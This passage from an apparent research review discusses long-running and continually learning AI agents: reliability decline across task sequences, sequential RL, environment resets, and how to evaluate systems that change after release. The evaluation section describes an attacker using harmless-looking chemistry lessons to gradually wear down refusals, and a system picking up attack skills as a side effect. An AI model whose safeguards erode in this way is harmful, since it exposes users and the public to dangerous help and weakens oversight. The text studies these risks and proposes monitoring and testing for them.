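The results on longer tasks would distinguish these two agents, but they wouldn't prove that either had learned during a task. An agent could also have a 25% success rate on the 160-hour tasks if its training had covered exactly a quarter of them.

*Long-running Agents* also distinguishes the time horizon from how long a process can run, which depends mostly on the harness. An agent that answers support requests for a month may never do a task that would take a person more than ten minutes.

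### Agents that run without resets

A few experiments keep agents running across tasks instead of giving them a clean start each time. *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) describes a study by Romain Froger and colleagues, who turned two agent benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks. The agent's conversation, memory, files and earlier actions carried over between tasks. Agents that did well on single tasks became noticeably less reliable as context and old errors accumulated.

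Voss gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how serious the decline was. The decline may not be a failure to learn, because if the tasks in a sequence have little in common, earlier experience can't help much and can get in the way. Still, an agent on a month-long project would also build up experience that is irrelevant to its current task.

Froger and colleagues reduced the problem with sequential reinforcement learning. They trained the model on whole sequences, rather than on separate tasks as in ordinary reinforcement learning, so that it could learn how an early action limits its later options. The improvement carried over to kinds of task that weren't in the training. If the benefit is large, developers could make agents more reliable over long periods by training them to work with a long history, without changing their weights during use.

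*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, examined the effect of resetting an agent's environment once, partway through a task. The reset helped on tasks where the agent did badly without one and hurt where it did well. We would expect this if some agents build on early errors and others on sound work. But regression to the mean would produce some of the same pattern, because the researchers grouped tasks by their scores without a reset. Comparing the reset runs with a second set of runs without a reset would show how much of the pattern the reset caused.

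The agents also took 4.3 fewer steps per request on average late in the task than early on. *LongDS-Bench* suggests that they explored and checked less, which would make early errors harder to catch. Fewer steps could equally mean that the agents had learned to navigate the data. Planting an error in an agent's early work could help distinguish the two explanations, since an agent that had stopped checking would be unlikely to notice it.

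### Testing agents that change after release

If agents do learn over weeks, a test at release measures only their initial abilities. An evaluator who let Claude Opus 5.5 play Earthborne Rangers only twice would have missed its later improvement. A short test could likewise miss a dangerous ability that develops later, such as breaking into computer systems.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, therefore propose evaluating how an AI system's behaviour develops with experience. They write the probability of an output $y$ as

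$$p(y \mid z_{s,t}, x)$$

where $x$ is the current input and $z_{s,t}$ is everything the system has accumulated by turn $t$ of session $s$, including its notes and any changes to its weights. Ordinary evaluations test the system at $z_{0,0}$ and assume that the result applies to every user. But an agent with frozen weights and a folder of notes already violates this assumption.

The changes may be unintended, and they may not be improvements. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a coding system that helps a security researcher with legitimate work and becomes fluent in attack techniques as a side effect. An attacker might also use a series of harmless-looking chemistry lessons to make a system gradually less likely to refuse harmful requests. Models' safeguards already weaken somewhat within long conversations. For systems that change their memory or weights after release, much of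 the evidence comes from deliberate retraining, so it is uncertain how often safeguards would weaken in normal use.

Testing a system after every change would be impractical. If 10,000 customers each used an agent for 100 sessions, testing after every session would take a million evaluations. Pacchiardi and colleagues instead suggest putting systems through long simulated histories before release and pausing their learning at intervals to test them. An evaluator might have an agent maintain a company's network for 30 simulated days, copy the agent every fifth day and test each copy's ability to attack other systems. The data would also be used to train monitors to forecast how a deployed system is likely to change.

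Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in experience might grow until two copies of the same agent behave quite differently, which would prevent accurate long-range forecasts. They also acknowledge that agents might settle into several distinct patterns of behaviour, some of which never appear in the simulation. No number of harmless histories can rule out a danger, although a single bad one is enough to show that it exists. The researchers therefore also recommend that developers build systems that are easier to predict, for example by limiting which experiences can change them and adding a mechanism to pause or undo learning.
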